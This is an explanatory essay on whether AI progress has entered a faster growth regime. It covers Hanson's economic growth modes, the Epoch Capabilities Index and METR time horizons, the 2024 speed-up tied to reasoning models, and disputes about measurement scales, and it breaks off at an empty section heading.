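# Is AI progress accelerating into a new growth regime, and what drives such changes?

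## What a new growth regime in AI would be

A growth regime is a period in which progress follows one stable pattern, such as the same gain every year or the same doubling time. Artificial intelligence (AI) would enter a new regime if its systems began to improve in a different pattern, or at a different pace that lasted. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically.

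METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the question more concrete in November 2026. METR evaluates advanced AI systems, and Anthropic is one of the leading companies that build them. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the assessment's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. "Twice the pace" could describe several quite different situations, and only some of them would amount to a new regime.

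### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. The program works through huge quantities of text, images or exercises, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. Training compute is the number of basic arithmetic operations this takes. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

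More compute usually produces a better model, and so do better methods. Algorithmic progress is improvement that gives the same capability for less compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about two and a half times a year. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a company that uses four times the training compute with methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. That total doesn't show how much of the gain came from added compute and how much from better methods, and a good part of the debate about what drives AI progress is about that split.

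Developers continue training a model after it has learned from its initial data. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the result automatically, such as writing code that must pass tests. Its best-known product is the reasoning model, which has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Writing these steps takes extra computation each time somebody uses the model, and Bengio and colleagues report that the steps brought particularly large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The practice spread quickly, and by the time Transformer published *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the developers of all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning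 to improve reasoning.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date. It can never fall, and it rises in steps, staying flat for weeks or months until a model with a higher score appears.

### Four things called acceleration

The frontier's level is its score on a given date, say 100 points, and its rate is the number of points it gains in a year. Strictly speaking, acceleration is a lasting rise in that rate, but people talking about AI use the word for at least four things.

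One is a jump, which raises the level without changing the later growth rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered this as an explanation for the strong results of Anthropic's model Mythos. Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessors, which suggests it was about five times larger, so Anthropic may have made a single, unusually large increase in training compute. Such an increase brings forward gains that would have come anyway, and the company cannot repeat it with every release.

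People also speak of acceleration when the slope changes once and then stays at its new value, or when it keeps rising year after year. For example, suppose a frontier stands at 100 and has been gaining 10 points a year. In curve A, it jumps 5 points and then keeps its old slope. In curve B, it doesn't jump, but its slope doubles to 20 points a year. In curve C, the slope starts at 10 points a year and grows smoothly by 50% a year, reaching 15 after one year and 22.5 after two.

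| Time since the change | No change | Curve A (jump) | Curve B (slope doubles) | Curve C (slope keeps rising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 105 | 110 | 110 | 105.5 |
| 12 months | 110 | 115 | 120 | 112.3 |
| 24 months | 120 | 125 | 140 | 130.8 |
| 48 months | 140 | 145 | 180 | 200.2 |

Curve A, which has no acceleration, stays ahead of B until six months, when both reach 110. C is then only half a point above where it would have been had nothing happened, a difference too small to distinguish from the ordinary scatter of test scores. By 24 months A is at 125, B at 140 and C at 130.8. B is still ahead, and C overtakes it only after a little more than three years. Early data therefore cannot separate the cases, and they mislead by making jumps look more significant than they are and hiding compounding. The stepwise movement of the frontier adds to the problem, because every new record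 looks like a jump on the day it arrives, whatever the underlying slope.

The same difficulty arises with real scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The study then tested how well each curve, fitted to earlier results, predicted later ones. On three of the measures it found strong evidence of a speed-up, and the best description combined a jump with a steeper slope, in effect A and B at once. But on each individual measure, several other upward-bending curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not identify the growth law.

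The fourth thing people mean by acceleration is a self-sustaining process. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as the case in which AI systems are sufficient to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Suppose the frontier is following curve C. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the curve would keep bending upward with the research staff and the stock of chips frozen at today's levels, but not if it bends upward only because companies hire more people and buy more chips every year. The chart looks the same in both cases, however long one watches it. Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends, roughly, on how strongly better models speed up the search for better methods, compared with how fast that search gets harder. Acceleration can also sustain itself for a while and then stop doing so when some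 part of the work that AI does not help with becomes the bottleneck, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

Many writers discuss this under the name "recursive self-improvement". In a note for METR, two of the paper's economists explained that they avoid the term because people use it in different ways. Some apply it to any feedback from models to the making of models, others only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others to AI that improves itself with no human help. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it has begun. AI has met the loosest definition for a long time, while meeting the strictest would mean that AI research no longer needed humans.

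### Where the idea of successive regimes comes from

The idea of growth as a series of regimes comes from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson tried to describe estimates of world output over two million years with a handful of exponential curves. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it counts as a single regime even though output rises by more each year in absolute terms.

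Hanson's preferred version has three such modes. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under foraging and every 909 years under farming, and the doubling time of the industrial mode is 6.3 years. Growth was thus about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and more than 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. The actual world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained that the switch to industry was still under way, since the industrial mode overtakes farming only around 2020 in the model. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his later popular article in IEEE Spectrum, used the observed 15 years and put the industrial speed-up at a factor of 60.

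In Hanson's account, an economy speeds up when a faster-growing activity starts as a tiny part of the whole and keeps its pace until it dominates, so that the total grows at its speed. This happens very occasionally, since most such activities slow down when they run up against the size of the economy around them. A participant in the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* sketched how this might look with AI. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, then by the time it makes up a tenth of the total it would add about five percentage points to yearly growth, and twice that a year or two later. Such transitions can be abrupt or gradual. In Hanson's model, the transition from foraging to farming is abrupt because farming competed with foraging for land and labour and largely replaced it. The later transition to industry is gradual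 because industry and farming helped each other grow.

Hanson estimated that if another, faster growth mode is possible, and if it outpaces industry by a factor similar to the earlier ones, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. The change would probably arrive within a century or so.

The evidence for those conditions is only two transitions, or three if one counts the growth of animal brains before there was any economy, as Hanson tentatively does. The forecast also depends on modelling choices that the data cannot settle. A second version of the model, a plain sum of four exponentials, fitted the same 54 data points almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it allowed the next doubling time to be anything from under three weeks to four years. One way of extrapolating from the preferred version put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, dates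 that had already passed when Hanson revised the paper. The older output figures come from population estimates rather than measurements of output, and the series has only two such estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC.

A researcher whose rival model has growth accelerating continuously made a related complaint in the discussion of Garfinkel's paper. Hanson extrapolates from past explosions, "the few that we know of", and like almost everyone in this literature does not specify statistically what would count as a bad fit. Any curve fits if the allowance for error is loose enough. Garfinkel doubted that growth within each era was exponential. He thought that, if growth did not accelerate continuously, each earlier era most likely followed no simple curve. The number of abrupt speed-ups in the record is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year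 doubling* reports a search for occasions when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The only candidates fall between 10,000 and 3,000 BC. By that test, the Industrial Revolution, the best documented case of a regime change, was too gradual to count.

Hanson has presented his headline numbers cautiously. The abstract of a later version of the paper says the pattern only "weakly" suggests a new mode, and when the magazine article appeared with the words "I expect", Hanson remarked that the last draft had said "may". In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky saw no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed, though he found Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. That seems about right. The history is a good reason to take the possibility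 of a regime change seriously, but a poor guide to when one would come or how fast the new regime would be. It also concerns the output of whole economies, so it has no direct bearing on the scores of AI models.

For those, the evidence has to come from AI itself, and it has to show whether progress sped up, why, and whether the acceleration will last, which people often conflate. METR's assessment of Anthropic touches on all three questions, with very different degrees of confidence. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace around the central estimate of two, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this doesn't establish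 whether progress would still be accelerating if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing.

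## How AI progress is measured, and why the scale matters

Anyone who says that AI is improving twice as fast as before needs a scale on which to compare one year's improvement with another's. Raw benchmark scores don't provide one. Models of different ability can all score near 0% on a hard test or near 100% on an easy one, and models improve so quickly that a test often separates them for only a year or two. Researchers have built two scales that cover a wider range of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from several dozen benchmarks into a single number. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

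### Putting models and tests on one scale

The ECI rests on item response theory, a set of statistical methods for analysing exams. In its usual form, the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability, the question's difficulty and how sharply the question discriminates, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this to AI by treating each model as a person and each whole benchmark as one question. The average score takes the place of the chance of a correct answer:

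score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%, one unit above scores 88%, and one and a half units above scores 95%. Equal gains in capability therefore add fewer and fewer points as a model's score approaches 100%.

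The formula can also be used to compare models with no benchmark in common. For example, two benchmarks might both have a slope of 2. On the easy one, with a difficulty of 1, model P scores 50% and model Q scores 88%, so P's capability is 1 and Q's is 2. Q scores 27% on the hard one, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 2.5. Model R scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 3. Because Q has a score on both benchmarks, P and R can be placed on the same scale, where they are two units apart.

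Nobody knows these values beforehand, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed both by convention, giving a benchmark of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 and its successor GPT-5 scored 2.65. The published ECI uses the same approach with a different zero and unit, and on it GPT-5 scores 150.

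A single number cannot describe everything a model does. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. But on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for about 71% of the variation on average. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't build in any particular trend over time.

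### How soon a speed-up would show

Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data whether the method could detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose capability began rising twice as fast on a certain date, and new benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, then generated noisy benchmark scores from the two trends. They used the method to estimate the models' capabilities from the scores alone. A program then fitted two straight lines to the capability frontier, joined at the date that gave the best fit, and reported an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

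The program detected the doubling within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Noise affected the delay by far the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did, which matters if a speed-up begins at one company. The size of the acceleration hardly affected the delay.

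The method is prone to false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the program reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If someone thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the pace of progress has doubled, an alarm should raise that estimate only to about 40%, even if the program never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, and the same caution applies to the break their program found in the real scores for 2024.

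### Task length as a yardstick

METR's scale is based on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program that does it, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

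To measure how long the tasks take, METR recruited professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

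Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is the same S-shape as in the ECI, but uses the logarithm of human time instead of a fitted difficulty. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 has a 67% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is 30 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate. The similar growth rates are weaker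 evidence than they seem, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, not the model's chance on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of skilled people who are new to the work. When METR gave contractors problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

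Between 2019 and early 2025 the frontier horizon doubled about every seven months. A doubling time of d days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/d) a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | Long-run trend |
| 165 days | 4.6 times | Models since 2023, original tasks |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | Models since 2023, revised tasks |
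| 105 days | 11 times | About half of seven months |

If the doubling time falls from seven months to 105 days, progress is "twice as fast" when measured in doublings per year, but the yearly growth factor more than triples.

The two middle rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human completion times for only five of those 31. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, while the one since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR re-estimated fewer models than before, but the two sets mostly overlapped. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably represented a slightly different mix of difficulty. So a reasonable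 change in the choice of tasks can speed up measured progress by about a quarter.

Those long tasks matter more with each release. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, as Understanding AI explained when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. The model's measured horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Alexander Barry's note for METR (2026) showed that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every task shorter than 15 minutes reduces its horizon from 12 hours to 9. Its failures on a few trivial tasks had made the fitted curve slope too gently, which lengthened the estimated horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon to about seven hours.

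In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November it published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

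The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, because many errors affect all models alike. If the two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the growth rate hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. However, an error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate too. Thomas Kwa acknowledged in a January note for METR (2026) that if METR has misjudged the length of the long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

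### The dispute about the axis

More tasks and better timing would reduce these errors, but they wouldn't answer a more basic objection to both scales, which goes roughly like this:

1. To show that progress accelerated, one needs a scale on which equal distances stand for equal improvements.
2. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon has natural units that guarantee this.
3. Stretching a scale unevenly keeps all the models in the same order, but can turn a straight line into a curve or a curve into a straight line.
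4. A bend in either chart may therefore come from the scale and not from the models.
5. The two scales use similar kinds of tests, so if both charts bend at the same time, the tests may be the common cause.

The critics want a scale like temperature, where physics gives a reason to treat an increase from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius as equal to one from 20 to 30. On the ECI, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same improvement as going from 73% to 88% only because Epoch AI chose that particular S-curve. Other S-curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models somewhat differently.

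Hours measure human work, though they look like a more natural unit. On a linear axis of hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at just under five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about twelve, is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone would accept as a description of how AI developed. On a logarithmic axis, the same step is about 1.3 doublings, compared with roughly 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The logarithmic axis is much more sensible, but using it is still a choice. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so the steady line of the ECI and the steep curve of the horizon do not contradict each other.

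Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in time horizon are not equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks took humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than those METR has used.

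A task with many steps best illustrates the worry about a shared cause. If a task requires 20 steps to all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the success rate on the whole task from 36% to 67%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement raises the score by three percentage points. METR's shortest tasks are single steps and its longer ones are projects, so a model that improves steadily could appear to speed up as it moves from the short tasks to the long ones. The ECI added many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning from 2024 onwards, just when companies were training models to reason. Its slope parameter should correct for benchmarks whose scores rise more steeply with ability, but it does so fully only if the S-curve has the same shape for every benchmark.

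Defenders of the scales can reply that a conventional unit is still useful if everyone keeps it fixed. Whether the ECI rose twice as fast after a given date is then a factual question, even if the answer doesn't show how much "smarter" the models became. Stretching the scale also can't explain away a sudden break. If a line suddenly becomes twice as steep, it does so on any smoothly stretched axis, because the stretching affects the days just before and just after equally. A critic would need something in the tests that changes at the same point, such as the switch from single steps to projects. A gradual acceleration is much easier to explain away, but scores are noisy enough that it can be hard to tell apart from a sudden break, as Epoch AI found with its eight curves.

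Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability from which tasks it passed, without converting the result back into hours. After they adjusted only the zero and the unit of their scale, their estimates almost coincided with METR's published trend. This is some evidence that the shape of METR's trend depends little on the conversion into hours, although it could still depend partly on METR's choice of tasks.

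The scales have also been used to make forecasts, with mixed results. METR measured new models during 2025 and found growth consistent with the earlier trend. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 hours to allow for a faster recent pace. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Successful forecasts are a good reason to think that a scale tracks something regular, but they can't establish that its steps are equal, because a forecast that succeeds on one scale would also succeed if the scale and the forecast were smoothly stretched in the same way.

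METR's best evidence that task length is a meaningful measure for AI is that success falls fairly smoothly as length increases. Across the original tasks, the logarithm of the time humans needed accounted for 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also takes the clear trend over time as a sign that the horizon measures something real. But Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between length and success for video-understanding tasks, and that other researchers found little connection across a broad range of paid work. In a set of freelance software jobs, price, which should roughly reflect the hours needed, didn't correlate with success either, and METR's Kwa could not explain why.

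On balance, the objection means that neither chart can be read as a measure of how much intelligence AI has gained. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that models began to improve faster at a particular kind of task. The serious problem for that claim is that the faster improvement may be an artefact of the tests, and the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon does little to rule this out.

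### What the scales leave out

Both scales draw mostly on verifiable tasks, which suit reinforcement learning best, so measured progress may well be faster than progress on other tasks. The ECI leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and it does not measure a model's speed or price. Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, adds unreleased models but has the same general difficulty. The time horizon also varies widely between fields. Kwa reports that it is similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

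To find out how much the tidiness of their tasks mattered, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend extends beyond neat exercises, though even the messier tasks were scored automatically. Work can also pass an automatic test without being usable. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the tests of one popular benchmark.

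Open-ended work is the largest gap, and METR's November update began to address it. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research includes designing good evaluations and choosing which idea to pursue next, and it can take months to learn whether such a choice was right. A doubling of the pace on tasks with quick, automatic scoring is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at this part of research.

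## The faster trend since 2024 and the arrival of reasoning models

The 2024 speed-up has more data behind it than any other reported on these scales. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the frontier has since risen faster on most measures with a long enough record. It is less clear exactly when the change began and how much of it will last.

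### Four measures and eight curves

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for the change in the ECI, in the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and in two indices it built for the study. One index combines several mathematics benchmarks, from school competition problems to the much harder ones in FrontierMath. The other uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

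Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | A constant rate |
| Split by model type | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a new slope |
| Line that may bend | A straight line, or two that meet | At most one change of slope |
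| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A rate that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that keeps rising, in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A rate that rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at the date t₀ |

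The time horizons are already expressed as logarithms, so a straight line means the doubling time is constant, and an exponential curve means it keeps shrinking.

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict poorly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024, measured the curve's error over the next six months of results, and then repeated the process, adding one result each time. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is. The main conclusions held in all four.

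The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, splitting the models by type gave the best predictions, with an immediate jump for reasoning models and then a slope two to three times as steep. The test slightly favored this split because Epoch AI chose it after seeing that reasoning models had done well, which a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have done.

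WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark is too unlike the tasks companies train on, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. However, the index has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of slope could easily go undetected. It would take several more cases like this to show that the speed-up is confined to certain tasks.

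Epoch AI could not settle on one growth law because the best-fitting curve could change when some results were left out. It tested this by removing results one at a time, or a tenth of the record at a time, and on each measure several upward-bending curves remained in contention. Curves of different shapes can give nearly the same scores through 2026. For example, a quadratic drawn through GPT-4, o1 and Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that led the ECI in June 2026, comes within 0.6 points of GPT-5's score. It puts the frontier at about 171 at the end of 2026, where Epoch AI's later straight line for reasoning models gives 170. By the end of 2028 the quadratic would reach about 210 and the straight line 198, but that difference can't be checked against data yet.

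### April or September 2024

Epoch AI has published two analyses of the change in the ECI that look inconsistent. In one, with data up to December 2025, it fitted a line with a single bend to the overall frontier and placed the bend on 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. In a later one, with data from September 2026, it fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models.

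| Description | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Single bend in April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| Split by model type from September 2024 | 6 | 14 |
| End points of the split only | 5.8 | 14.9 |

The last row is a simple check on the split. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5, the last leading non-reasoning model, scored 137.6 in February 2025, a gain of 5.8 points a year. Scores rose by 14.9 points a year from o1-mini, at 136.6, to Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 in June 2026. The fitted lines give slightly different figures because they also include the models in between.

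The two "before" figures differ mainly because they cover different years. The split starts at GPT-4, while the analysis with the April bend starts in December 2021, when the best models scored below 110, so it includes the steep climb to GPT-4.

The underlying results differ less than the dates do. A bent line cannot represent a jump, because its two segments have to meet, but the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models contains one. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line starts at 137.3 while the non-reasoning line stands at 132.6, a gap that would have taken about nine months to close at the old pace. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in early February 2024. A bent line fitted to both groups of models will therefore tend to bend in the first half of 2024, even if nothing changed until September.

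Still, I-beams of evidence this thin shouldn't carry too much weight.

The bent line is based on 17 record scores, and the 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The data favoured a bend over a single straight line by a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who had thought an acceleration as likely as not should now think it about 85% likely. Epoch AI didn't compare the bend with smooth exponential growth in that analysis.

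Some of the acceleration seems to have come before reasoning models. In February 2024 the best non-reasoning model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had almost a year earlier. Over the next twelve months the non-reasoning frontier rose by 11 points. The average of six points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that its rivals needed a year to catch up, or its true score may have been lower, since the 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. Companies may also have already been using more reinforcement learning before they released anything called a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's April study, the split isn't clean, because several changes in training and use arrived within a few months of each other.

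Time horizons also began growing faster at about the same time. The Epoch AI analysis that found the April bend put this change in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterward. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which means roughly 50% more doublings a year in 2025 than historically. After METR's January 2026 revision, *METR Time Horizons* gave a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, twice the old pace. All three comparisons show a speed-up, though its size depends on the choice of tasks and years.

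The uneven difficulty of METR's tasks probably makes this speed-up look smaller than it was. On METR's original estimates, the frontier time horizon rose from 5 minutes to 30 between GPT-4 and the autumn of 2024. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length in that range. After that, models had to complete harder tasks to extend the horizon, yet it grew faster.

### How reinforcement learning raised the scores

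Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The reinforcement learning that follows teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Suppose the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes 16 solutions, and a program finds that three of them reach the right number. Training then adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce working like that in those three. Nobody has to write an example solution or read the attempts. If working through more steps makes success more likely, training will also favour longer working, so the model will use more computation on each answer when people use it.

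Mathematics and programming suit this procedure because checking an answer takes seconds, costs little and leaves little room for dispute. Developers can therefore run the procedure on enormous numbers of tasks. There is no such check for a choice between two research directions. The model must also be able to solve a task at least occasionally, because if all 16 attempts fail, there is no success to reinforce.

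The gains extended beyond METR's own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were all doubling every two to six months. But these tests, too, have answers a computer can check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a gap in level, so horizons on real work could still have grown faster after 2024, from a much lower base.

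The evidence so far shows only that reinforcement learning could have caused the acceleration. The best evidence that it did comes from pairs of models that share the same pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1, built on V3, less than a month later. Epoch AI estimates that R1's extra training used about 18% as much compute as training V3. The ECI score rose from 133.1 for V3 to 139.7 for R1, a gain that took a year under the old trend. The American company xAI apparently used the same pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4, but far more reinforcement learning for Grok 4, which scored 7.8 points higher. In both pairs, other improvements may also have raised the later model's score, and R1 writes much longer answers than V3.

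OpenAI's pretraining record supports the same conclusion. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, and developers can measure it before any reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell slowly from 2022 until February 2026, when it began falling much faster, about 17 months after the first reasoning models. A fit with only one bend could miss a smaller change in 2024. Even so, the ECI scores of OpenAI's models began rising much faster while their pretraining was improving only slowly.

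The companies also sped up at different times. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024, and then by 7.6 points in the five weeks to o1-mini. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), an ongoing thread of short posts begun that year, points out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. This timing fits a method that each company had to learn to use at scale better than it fits a cause that affected the whole industry at once, such as cheaper chips. AI help with research is also unlikely to explain the 2024 acceleration, because the coding agents of the time were not good enough.

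None of this separates the effects of better training from those of more computation per answer, because developers adopted them together and a reasoning model needs both. The distinction matters because a company pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time somebody uses the model. *METR Time Horizons* mentions an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that spending more per answer was the main cause of recent gains. If so, customers' willingness to pay and wait for longer answers would limit further gains.

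### The case that the gain was temporary

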